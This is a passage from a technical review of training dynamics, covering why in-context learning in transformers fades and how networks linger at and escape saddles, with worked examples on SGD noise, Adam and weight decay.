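The images were handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, with 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight labeled images followed by an unlabeled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so both strategies gave the right answer.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. The in-context test used two characters and randomly labeled them 0 and 1, which made stored labels useless and put chance accuracy at 50 percent. The in-weights test kept the training labels but left the tested character out of the eight examples.

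In a 12-layer transformer, accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then slowly declined, in runs of up to 50 million steps. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Wider token vectors and a larger number of characters slowed the decline, but adding layers had no consistent effect. When the network could use only one strategy, extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but did not consistently help in-context learning. Singh and colleagues therefore suggested that the two strategies compete for space in the token vectors, and that extra width reduces this competition.

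L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted, although the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. Weight decay on the image encoder or the feedforward layers also reduced the fading, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. These results suggest that in-context learning needs smaller weights than in-weights learning. They are weak evidence about saddles, because a penalty changes the loss and can create a minimum where there was none. L2 regularization also may not help in general. On a similar task, *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) found that transformers with L2 regularization did worse than ordinary ones.

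### What replaces in-context learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Each input had two labeled images and one unlabeled image. Rotations and flips increased the number of characters to 12,800.

The final strategy was a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning. The network stores each character's label in its weights, but it can output that label only if it appears somewhere in the input. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had label 25. If a test sequence swaps the two labels and then presents X as the query, in-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid gives 24. The share of in-context answers on such tests rose early in training and later fell to zero.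 Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The two strategies share most of the second layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information from each image to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then select the label whose image resembles the last image and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid, the second layer still selects and copies a label, but in the first layer each label attends mainly to itself rather than to the preceding image.

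Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping weights between checkpoints from the same training run. Replacing the second layer of each earlier checkpoint with the one from the end of training hardly changed the network's behavior, except during the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer at a chosen checkpoint nearly stopped further change. The switch between strategies therefore takes place mainly in the first layer.

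The shared layer also helps in-context learning appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when it was given the finished second layer from an ordinary run. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

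### A minimal model of the competition

They reproduced the rise and fall with four vectors. Vector a stands for the first layer's part in in-context learning, d for its part in the hybrid, and b and c for the second layer that both strategies use. Stars mark the target values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + ρ‖a‖²‖d‖².

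Learning either strategy makes one factor of the product small. The constant μ prevents in-context learning from reducing the loss to zero, and the last term penalizes having both strategies at once. In the simulations, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made the hybrid slower to learn. The model acquired in-context learning first and then lost it when μ = ρ = 0.1, but kept it when μ = 0.

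This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original task, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, so the match was imperfect. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

They suspect that a saddle causes the model's early plateau, before it has learned either strategy. But the in-context solution is not a saddle in this model. In a version with single numbers instead of vectors and all targets equal to 1, the loss at a = b = c = 1 and d = 0 is μ = 0.1, and its slope with respect to d is −2μ = −0.2. The slope is not zero, so the hybrid starts to grow immediately, even from exactly zero.

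There is no critical point nearby either. Multiplying a and d by a factor slightly above 1 and dividing b by it leaves both triple products unchanged, so it affects only the last term. This effect must vanish at a critical point, so a or d must be 0. If a = 0, there is no in-context learning. If d = 0, the slope with respect to d vanishes only when b or c has no component along its target, which also rules out in-context learning. So in the minimal model, in-context learning fades by slow drift down a slope.

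### Ridge regression and memorized tasks

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a task in which both the general and the specialized solution have exact formulas. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples y = t·x + noise, where t is a hidden vector with eight entries. The hidden vectors come from a fixed list of M training tasks (M is the task diversity), whereas the linear attention experiments used a new vector for every sequence.

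The general solution is ridge regression, a form of least squares that favors small coefficients. If the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds their targets and σ² is the noise variance, it estimates the hidden vector as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This works for tasks that were not used in training. The specialized solution instead averages the training tasks, weighting task m by exp(−Eₘ/2σ²), where Eₘ is the task's total squared error on the examples. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

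For example, suppose x is a single number and the training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1. The noise variance is 0.125, as in the experiments, and a new task with t = 0.5 has two examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates t as 1/2.125, or about 0.47. The specialized solution estimates 1.00, because it treats the new task as the closer of the two training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at different task diversities:

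| Training tasks M | Loss on new tasks during training | Behavior at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | dips partway towards ridge, then rises | specialized |
| 16 to 128 | falls towards ridge, then rises | specialized |
| 182 and 256 | falls, then rises partway | in between |
| 362 or more | falls and stays low | close to ridge |

The loss on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps for 16 training tasks and after 14,700 steps for 128.

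### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the change with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n data samples, the probability of the weights in a small region around a solution w is roughly proportional to

exp(−n·ℓ(w) − λ(w)·ln n),

where ℓ(w) is the solution's average loss and λ(w) is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The first term grows faster with n than the second, so a simple solution can be more probable at first and a more accurate one later. If the specialized solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 10, it takes over after about 9,100 samples. With a loss difference of only 0.001, it takes over after about 117,000.

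To estimate λ(w), they sampled weights near w, favoring those with lower loss, and measured how far the sample's average loss exceeded the loss at w. They then multiplied this excess by the constant that controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. λ(w) is a count of effective parameters in which flatter directions count less. At a minimum, a direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ(w), one in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

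The measurements mostly agreed with the theory. As M increased, the specialized solution's loss advantage shrank. Its local learning coefficient grew and passed that of ridge regression at about the task diversity where the fading began. But the coefficient stopped growing above 32 tasks, possibly because the transformers only approximated the specialized solution. The theory also predicts that every network will eventually move away from ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues considered limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons, but did not settle on one.

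*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. It models a transformer's output as a weighted average of the general and specialized predictions. The log-odds in favor of the specialized prediction equal a term that grows with training minus a penalty for the specialized solution's extra complexity. With three fitted constants per setting, this formula closely matched transformers' outputs throughout training on three kinds of task. It also correctly predicted that the time until the specialized solution takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

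Neither account reveals much about saddles. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts an S-shaped takeover that resembles the growth of a mode after a saddle, but it describes outputs, not weights. The Bayesian result assumes that both solutions are local minima, which gradient flow could never leave. Estimating λ doesn't test this assumption, because the estimate gives a number at any point, even one where the gradient is not zero.

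### Telling a saddle from slow drift

Let x be the size of the weight combination that leads away from a solution, and suppose that it initially obeys dx/dt = g + kx. At an exact saddle, g = 0 and x grows exponentially from whatever is left over when the network arrives. On a slope, g is positive and x grows even from zero. The time until x reaches 1 therefore depends differently on its starting value:

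| Case | Start at x = 10⁻³ | Start at x = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact saddle (g = 0, k = 1) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Slightly tilted saddle (g = 0.01, k = 1) | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Constant slope (g = 0.1, k = 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Smaller starting weights should keep a network near an exact saddle for longer but make little difference if the network is on a slope. None of the three studies reports this test for the in-context solution. In 2023, Singh and colleagues left initialization schemes to future work, and in 2025 they varied the random seed, which changed when the in-context solution faded. Carroll and colleagues started all their main runs from the same weights.

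The three studies also do not report the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss when in-context learning was at its peak. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured the curvature on a plateau in a different task. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −0.005 and the largest about 2.8, so the loss curved gently downward in at least one direction. After training converged, the smallest eigenvalue was slightly positive.

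Negative curvature also occurs on slopes, so it is not enough to identify a saddle. Nor does it guarantee a transition. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found it necessary but not sufficient for grokking, a late change from memorizing the training data to generalizing. A network can also linger where there is no critical point. In simulations of a single attention layer, *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) found that training got stuck in a flat region of this kind.

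The evidence on whether the networks leave along a few directions is only indirect. The weight exchanges trace the change to the first layer, but its attention matrices still contain about 16,000 weights. Carroll and colleagues plotted their transformers' outputs on two principal components and found that they turned towards ridge regression and then away again. These components captured 27.5 percent of the variation in outputs across all runs, but we can't tell from this how many directions the weights moved in.

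### A plateau that is slightly tilted

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out such a distinction for an earlier stage of training. Their two-layer transformers predicted sequences from K fixed Markov chains. With K between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, the loss stayed on a plateau at the unigram strategy until the networks learned the bigram strategy, which works for new chains. The networks later drifted towards recognizing the training chains.

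In a simplified version of the transformer, two numbers control the exit from this plateau, the first layer's attention to the previous token (δ) and the strength of matching in the second layer (β). In a rough calculation, the loss near β = δ = 0 depends only on the product βδ, which makes the plateau a saddle. A more careful calculation for finite sequences adds small terms proportional to β and δ separately. These terms give the loss a small slope at β = δ = 0, so both numbers should grow in proportion to time t from the start.

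Gibson and colleagues tested this by redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to t, but δ now grew as t². A steady push can therefore end a plateau that looks like a saddle. They ran this test only for the appearance of in-context learning, not for its later fading.

They did find competition earlier in training, between learning the bigram strategy and going straight to memorizing. When the bigram circuit was made to learn more slowly, the network needed roughly twice as many chains to learn the bigram strategy instead of going straight to memorizing. Giving the network the identity of each chain raised that number tenfold. Competition and slow drift are compatible explanations, since competition concerns which parts of the network change and slow drift concerns the shape of the loss.

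A similar tilt should exist at the ridge solution. With unlimited tasks, ridge regression is optimal, so weights that compute it exactly have zero gradient. With M tasks, the gradient at those weights is an average of M random contributions. Its typical size shrinks as 1/√M, but it is almost never exactly zero, so the weights are almost never at a critical point. Noise similarly moved the critical points away from the true solution in the two-neuron network of Maleknia and Sato. A minimum or a saddle may still lie nearby, and the experiments on ridge regression do not show which.

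### Fading in models without saddles

The same rise and fall can occur without a saddle. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* analyzes kernel regression on the linear regression task. A kernel model adds up fixed functions of its input and learns only their coefficients. Its squared loss is convex, so every critical point is a global minimum.

As the amount of data grows, the model learns the specialized solution one polynomial degree at a time. It starts with the average training task, then learns a third-degree term, the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples multiplied by the new input, which is close to ridge regression when there are many examples. In this account, the general solution consists of these early terms of the specialized one. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails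 are). Learning them improves predictions for training tasks but pulls predictions for new tasks towards the training ones.

A network with fixed random features showed the same pattern during ordinary gradient training. Its error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million training sequences, as it learned the third-degree term, and rose again after about 10 million. Another such network was trained on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. It still generalized after a billion sequences.

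The theory also correctly predicted an effect in transformers, whose features change during training. Three sets of 256 training tasks had the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis. Transformers trained on ordinary Gaussian tasks began memorizing earliest. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 percent of its usual value delayed memorization, and removing it kept the transformers generalizing throughout the experiment. These transformers may still have passed near saddles, but the kernel models show that the fading does not require a saddle.

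## What sets how long a visited solution lasts

A network stays near a saddle until some component that it isn't yet using grows large enough to change the output. The wait depends on how small that component is when the network arrives and on how fast it grows there. If its size x grows exponentially, dx/dt = kx, it reaches an ordinary size after

T = ln(1/x)/k.

The remaining error at the saddle determines the rate k. For a weight in an aligned two-layer linear network, k is the strength of that weight's mode.

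As in diagonal networks, a component keeps the growth it gained on earlier plateaus. During a plateau of length T₁ on which it grows at rate k₁, ln(1/x) falls by k₁T₁. If it started at α, its wait at the mth saddle is

T_m = (ln(1/α) − k₁T₁ − … − k_{m−1}T_{m−1}) / k_m.

The component with the shortest wait ends the plateau. The formula leaves out growth during the drops between plateaus, but these drops are short when α is small.

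Suppose that α is 10⁻⁶, so that ln(1/α) is 13.8, and that the first plateau lasts 10 time units. At the second saddle, a component grows at rate 0.2. If it grew at rate 1.2 during the first plateau, it needs another 9 time units to become large enough to end the second plateau. If it grew at 0.2 from the start, it needs another 59. The slope and curvature of the loss at a saddle are therefore not enough to predict how long a network will stay there. A component's earlier growth can also be reversed. In the two-input diagonal network, undoing the first input's earlier growth took half of the longest plateau.

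Each wait in this formula is proportional to ln(1/α), so smaller starting weights lengthen all the plateaus by the same factor. The jump times of diagonal networks are therefore simplest to express in units of ln(1/α).

The wait depends on the logarithm of the component's starting size x₀ because the component grows exponentially. If it instead grows as dx/dt = kx², the wait is roughly proportional to 1/x₀, which is far longer when x₀ is small. A constant push, as on a slightly tilted saddle, puts an upper limit on the wait however small x₀ is.

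### Only the small layers delay the first escape

A signal that passes through several small layers shrinks at each one, so depth can make the first plateau much longer. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese worked out how much longer for networks with smooth units such as tanh or GELU, a single output and squared loss. The first r layers start at scale ε and the remaining layers at an ordinary size. Rawal and DeWeese proved that the time to leave the origin is of order

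- 1/Γ for r = 1;
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2;
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging yx over the data, where y is the target and x is the input. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs.

The proof reduces the network to a chain of single weights. The layers' small weights shrink the signal so much that every unit responds almost linearly, so the network behaves like a product of matrices. In each layer, the gradient points almost entirely along one path, which carries the correlation with the target from input to output. Growth along this path soon outweighs the random starting weights.

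The small layers also grow at nearly the same pace. In a linear network, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighboring layers. With nonlinear units, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a unit's input and σ(z) its response. This expression is zero for linear units and about −0.0007 for tanh at z = 0.1. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the network has left the saddle.

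If the r small weights in the chain all equal w, and the other weights multiply to κ, then

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

because the gradient for each small weight contains the other r − 1. With κΓ = 1, growing from ε to 0.1 takes:

| Small layers r | Time for ε = 0.001 | Time for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |

A 20-layer network in which only two layers start small therefore has a logarithmic delay, like a two-layer network. The other 18 layers affect only the constant that multiplies the logarithm.

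To test the law, Rawal and DeWeese fitted this constant at one starting scale for each r from 1 to 6, then correctly predicted the escape times at other scales. The law also held for inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10, including when the targets came from the class labels, and for training with small random batches.

The theorem assumes that the starting network correlates positively with the target. Flipping the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so at most half of random starts from a symmetric distribution qualify. The law also requires Γ > 0. For independent inputs of 1 or −1 and the target x₁x₂, Γ is zero, and the wait depends instead on higher-order correlations, as it does for targets with a leap above 1.

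### Several features can escape together

With a single output, the average of yx is one vector, no matter how many features the target contains. Suppose the target is 3 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The network then leaves the origin along the direction (3, 1), and its correlations with the two features rise together, staying close to a ratio of 3 to 1.

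If each feature had its own output instead, the correlation between inputs and outputs would be a matrix with two modes. A linear network would learn the stronger mode first and visit a solution with only that mode. So the number of features in a target is a poor guide to the number of plateaus.

Features can also delay each other by partly canceling out. For two equally strong features of such inputs, Γ is proportional to the length of the sum of their directions. This length is 1.41 if the directions are perpendicular but only 0.17 if they are 170 degrees apart, so the escape takes about eight times as long. In Rawal and DeWeese's tests, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8 percent on average, while predictions that added the features' strengths and ignored their directions were off by 49 percent.

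These results end at the first escape. The network may still learn the nonlinear parts of the features in separate stages later.

### Separation by direction and by unit

A network visits a simple solution only if one component gets well ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues traced this lead to the data for linear networks and to the starting sizes for quadratic units. Their analysis also shows how large the lead becomes.

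In a linear network, every unit follows the same linear equations near the origin, so a direction with strength s grows as e^(st) in all units at once. By the time the strongest direction has grown from ε to an ordinary size, the next one has reached about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

Suppose two directions both start at size ε = 0.001. When the first reaches size 1, the second has reached only 0.01 if it is a third as strong as the first, but 0.5 if it is 90 percent as strong, which leaves no visible plateau between them. Since all the units grow along the same few directions, their weight matrix has low rank.

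In a quadratic unit, such as a head in linear attention, growth speeds up as the unit gets larger. The simplest model is again dv/dt = v². Dividing both sides by v² shows that 1/v falls at a constant rate of 1, so

1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − t.

Suppose one unit starts at size a and another at a smaller size b. The first reaches size 1 at time 1/a − 1, when the second has reached only

1/(1/b − 1/a + 1).

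If the two units start at a = 0.0011 and b = 0.001, the second is at only about 0.011 when the first reaches about 1. The first unit's 10 percent head start has grown into a 90-fold lead, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed at 10 percent. If both units start ten times smaller, the lead is about 900-fold.

Zhang and colleagues show that the same thing happens in their approximate equations for a full quadratic unit. When one unit reaches an ordinary size, the others are still of order ε, even if the data favor no direction. The weights are therefore sparse, with a few large units and many tiny ones.

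### Changing the width, the data and the start

The two mechanisms predict different responses to changes in width and data. Zhang and colleagues checked these predictions in linear networks and linear attention, using data with three strengths proportional to 1, 2^(−p) and 3^(−p). A smaller exponent p makes the strengths more equal. For a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and starting weights of 0.001, the waiting-time rule gives:

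| Exponent p | Strengths | Arrival times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 12.7, 25.3, 38.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 15.8, 22.3, 27.3 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 20.7, 20.7, 20.7 |

In the simulations, the linear network's later plateaus also became shorter as p fell. At p = 0 only the plateau at the origin remained, and the network went straight from rank zero to rank three. In linear attention, equal strengths shortened the plateaus but didn't remove them, because the heads still had different starting sizes.

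Adding neurons to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, while adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. With more random draws, the largest starting values are higher and closer together. The top two of 25 standard normal draws are typically around 1.97 and 1.52, and the top two of 100 are around 2.51 and 2.15. If we divide these values by 1,000 to get starting sizes, and each size grows as dv/dt = v², the top two of 25 grow large about 150 time units apart, and the top two of 100 only about 65 apart.

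This comparison keeps the scale of the starting weights fixed as the width changes. Jacot and colleagues saw plateaus lengthen in wider linear networks, but they also shrank the starting weights as the width increased.

Width can also help a network find a target that is hard to detect. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) studied targets equal to the product of k out of D inputs, each 1 or −1. They measured the diversity of the starting units as the number of independent functions needed to approximate all their responses. In their idealized model of noisy gradients, the target becomes detectable when this number times the number of fresh examples reaches D^(k−1), up to constants and logarithms. Making the starting units ten times as diverse therefore cuts the number of examples needed to about a tenth, but adding copies of the same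 neuron doesn't help.

Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, but large low-rank weights still produce some. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, the loss fell quickly at first and then went through several plateaus.

This fits the waiting-time rule. The network can immediately use the directions the large weights already contain, but the missing directions start at the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance is 0.001 and a missing direction grows at rate 1, it takes about 6.9 time units to grow to size 1. When the starting weights already had the rank the target needed, the loss fell exponentially without a plateau.

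The next component can also start small when the weights are large. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) studies a single neuron with N inputs that learns one of K hidden features. Its weight vector always has length 1, but a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to every feature. The initial overlap with the nearest feature is about √(2 ln(K)/N). With as many features as inputs, this is 0.30 for 100 inputs and 0.12 for 1,000.

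For features with skewed distributions, the learning time grows as N²/ln K, so the neuron with 1,000 inputs takes about 67 times as long. Simulations matched this scaling. Part of the slowdown comes from gradient noise, which requires smaller learning steps when the neuron has more inputs.

### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples. The resulting noise might seem likely to knock the weights off a saddle, but in a linear network it contains the same small weights as the gradient, so it is weak there too. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the noise for each mode, assuming aligned and balanced weights. In a two-layer network without label noise, a mode with current strength a and final strength s fluctuates with variance

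8(η/b)(s − a)²a²

per unit of time, where η is the step size and b the number of examples in a batch. The variance is zero at a = 0, peaks when the mode is half grown and returns to zero when the network has learned it. With four layers, the peak comes at 60 percent of the final strength. A burst of noise along a mode therefore shows that the network is in the middle of learning it.

In a simulation of a six-layer network, SGD learned five modes in the same order as ordinary gradient descent but took longer. One likely reason is that SGD's noise multiplies the weights, which slows their typical growth even when the average growth per step is the same. For example, a weight that grows by either 0 or 20 percent per step, with equal probability, typically needs 76 steps to grow 1,000-fold, while one that grows by a steady 10 percent needs 73.

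Such a small effect would not explain the largest gap that Corlouer and colleagues report, where SGD took about 200 time units to learn all the modes and a simulation of their continuous model of SGD took about 30. The model reproduces the order in which modes are learned much better than the timing.

Noise of equal size in every weight would limit the wait, because it doesn't vanish at the saddle. If it keeps a component at about 0.001, the wait is at most about 6.9/k, no matter how small the starting weights were.

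Label noise randomly changes the targets during training, even after the network fits the true targets. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that this noise makes the second layer oscillate and gradually shrinks the weights. A network that starts with weights so large that its features barely change can then begin to learn features. The shrinking could also bring the network closer to saddles it would otherwise have missed.

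### Step size and Adam

If the step size η is small enough for gradient descent to follow gradient flow, it affects only how many steps a plateau lasts. A plateau that lasts for time T under gradient flow takes T/η steps, so halving η doubles the number of steps.

Adam can shorten the time a network spends at a visited solution, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) approximates Adam by sign gradient flow, in which all weights move at the same speed and the gradient determines only their direction. The paper studies deep diagonal networks, where each coefficient is a product of L weights.

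If those weights all equal w, and s is the rate at which the loss falls as the coefficient increases from zero, then near the origin

- gradient flow gives dw/dt = s·w^(L−1);
- sign gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1.

Under sign gradient flow, w reaches 1 after about one time unit at any depth, even if it starts at 10⁻¹². Strong components also no longer grow faster than weak ones. With two layers, uncorrelated inputs and target coefficients 3 and 1, w has to reach √3 for the stronger component and 1 for the weaker one. The weaker component therefore finishes first, at time 1, and the stronger one at time 1.7. Gradient flow would learn the stronger component first, with a plateau before the weaker one if the starting weights were small.

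In a full weight matrix, each weight contributes to many modes, so this reversal doesn't necessarily occur. Training with Adam also doesn't always make components appear at once. In the 2023 experiments on ordinary transformers, the rank of the weight changes increased gradually under Adam.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model continues training on a new task, SGD with a small step size stayed stuck near saddles that Adam escaped. Larger steps would help SGD escape but can also make the model forget what it learned in pretraining.

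### Weight decay

Because it shrinks the weights, weight decay opposes the growth that ends a plateau. If the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, then near the origin a chain of L equal weights obeys

dw/dt = s·w^(L−1) − 2λw.

With two layers, weight decay lowers the growth rate from s to s − 2λ, so components take longer to appear, and those with s below 2λ never do. With three layers, weight decay turns the origin into a local minimum, and w grows only if it starts above 2λ/s. For s = 1 and λ = 0.001, w grows from a start of 0.003 but shrinks to zero from a start of 0.001.

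AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the scaled gradient. In the sign-flow approximation, this gives dw/dt = 1 − cw near the origin, where c is the strength of the decay. When w is small, the constant term is larger than the decay term, so the origin does not trap the weights, however deep the network is.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied linear networks with more than two layers, whose L2-regularized loss has local minima of different ranks. They showed that SGD can jump from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank but never back. This is the reverse of the usual saddle-to-saddle order, in which rank increases.

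Their proof concerns filling in missing matrix entries, where each training step uses one randomly chosen observed entry. By chance, a long run of steps may use entries from only r of the columns. During that run, weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns. If the run is long enough, those weights become so small that the decay outweighs any gradient step that could rebuild them. The learned matrix then stays at a rank of about r or less.

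The required run has a length T of order 1/(λη), up to logarithms, and occurs with probability at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T = 50 gives a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁵. In a simulation with these settings, a three-layer network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps, so jumps can be far more likely than the bound.

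At several points in this run, Wang and Jacot copied the network and trained the copies further with weaker decay and smaller steps. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry. In another test, all five networks with four layers jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three layers did.

Jumps appeared in a reasonable time only with large steps, which make training very noisy. The proof also assumes that SGD picks each entry independently. Training usually shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass, so a long enough run of entries from a few columns may never occur.

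## When a visited solution counts as a transient capability

Gradient flow never raises the training loss. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²,

which is zero or negative. A score that improves whenever the training loss falls therefore can't fade, however many saddles the network passes. If leaving a saddle makes a network worse, it does so on another measure, such as particular training examples, clean or shifted data, or a different task.

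The same argument limits how much worse a network can get on its own training examples. If the training loss L is an average of nonnegative errors, the average loss on a group that makes up a share p of the data is at most L/p. When L is 0.1, the loss on any tenth of the data is at most 1. If L goes to zero, so does the loss on every group. A capability can therefore fade and stay lost only if it is measured outside the training data or the training loss stays above zero.

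If every step uses fresh data, gradient flow lowers the expected loss on the whole data distribution, so the expected loss on new data from that distribution can't rise. A capability measured by expected loss can therefore fade only on a different distribution.

When training penalizes large weights, the loss plus the penalty can't rise, though the loss alone can. In a minimal model from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning fades only if the attention weight has such a penalty, however small. After the model learns in context, the force that keeps this weight large continues to weaken, and the weight shrinks once that force is about as small as the penalty. In the transformers of Singh and colleagues, however, a moderate penalty stopped the fading, so the penalty's effect depends on the model and on which weights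 it covers.

### What becomes of the solution

The table sorts the main cases by what happens to the visited solution's components.

| Case | Fate of the visited solution | Score that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network, well-separated modes | Kept | None; each mode only grows |
| Diagonal network, nearly uncorrelated inputs | Kept | None tested; no input switches off |
| ReLU network, orthogonal inputs | Kept | None; fitted examples stay fitted |
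| Linear attention | Kept | None tested on a separate task |
| Attention to three groups of tokens | Kept | None tested; only the distance from simpler predictors rose |
| Linear network, modes with opposite effects | Kept, but some outputs reverse | Error on those outputs |
| Linear network, noisy matrix | Kept, with noise added | Error against the true matrix |
| Diagonal network, correlated inputs | One input dropped | Whether the output rises with that input |
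| Two tanh neurons, noisy labels | Dropped | Error against the true function |
| In-context labeling of images | Dropped | Accuracy with new labels |
| In-context regression | Dropped | Loss on new tasks |
| Ordinary transformers with growing rank | Unknown | None tested |

Two-layer linear networks provide the clearest examples of solutions that networks keep. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that each jump in these networks only adds modes.

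Overfitting is harder to place. In the noisy matrix example, the signal component survives, but the accurate function does not.

In-context regression has a similar ambiguity. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* calls fading "an underfitting phenomenon", in which the network keeps the terms of the general solution and adds others. On that account, the general solution counts as kept. Whether a solution counts as kept therefore depends partly on how one divides the function into components. The test score doesn't depend on this division, which is a good reason to define a transient capability by its score.

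### An improvement that reverses

Outputs can also reverse on inputs that combine familiar features in a new way. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies a symmetric two-layer network, UUᵀ, trained to copy its input. Each training cluster has its center on a different axis, and the test point combines all the centers. The correct map is the identity, so every off-diagonal entry of UUᵀ should be zero.

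Let a₁ and a₂ be the average squared inputs in two directions, with a₁ larger. A small off-diagonal entry between them first grows at rate a₁ + a₂. Once the network has learned the stronger direction, the entry shrinks at rate (a₁ − a₂)/2. A positive entry temporarily moves the output for the test point closer to the correct answer.

For illustration, let a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, and let the test point be (1, 1). The table lists four maps in the order of such a reversal:

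| Map | Training loss | Squared error at the test point |
|---|---|---|
| ((0, 0), (0, 0)) | 0.75 | 2 |
| ((1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.09)) | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| ((1, 0), (0, 0)) | 0.25 | 1 |
| ((1, 0), (0, 1)) | 0 | 0 |

As the off-diagonal entries vanish, the training loss falls slightly while the test error more than doubles. Yang and colleagues call the early improvement an "illusion of generalizing". They saw the same fall, rise and fall in the test error of a diffusion model that generates images. They trained it on big red, big blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw a small blue one.

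In their simpler networks, the reversal was strongest when the inputs had few dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the test loss fell more slowly for a while but did not rise.

### The length of training

As α goes to zero, the plateaus that Pesme and Flammarion analyzed outlast any fixed training time. One could therefore object that calling a solution "transient" describes when training stops rather than the network itself.

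The two-input diagonal network shows how much the stopping time matters. Suppose the test is whether the output increases with the first input, which is true only between rescaled times 5 and 6.67. If training stops at ordinary time 300, the result depends on α:

| α | Passes the test between | Result at time 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 35 and 46 | Gained and lost |
| 10⁻⁶ | 69 and 92 | Gained and lost |
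| 10⁻²⁰ | 230 and 307 | Still passes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 345 and 461 | Has not passed yet |

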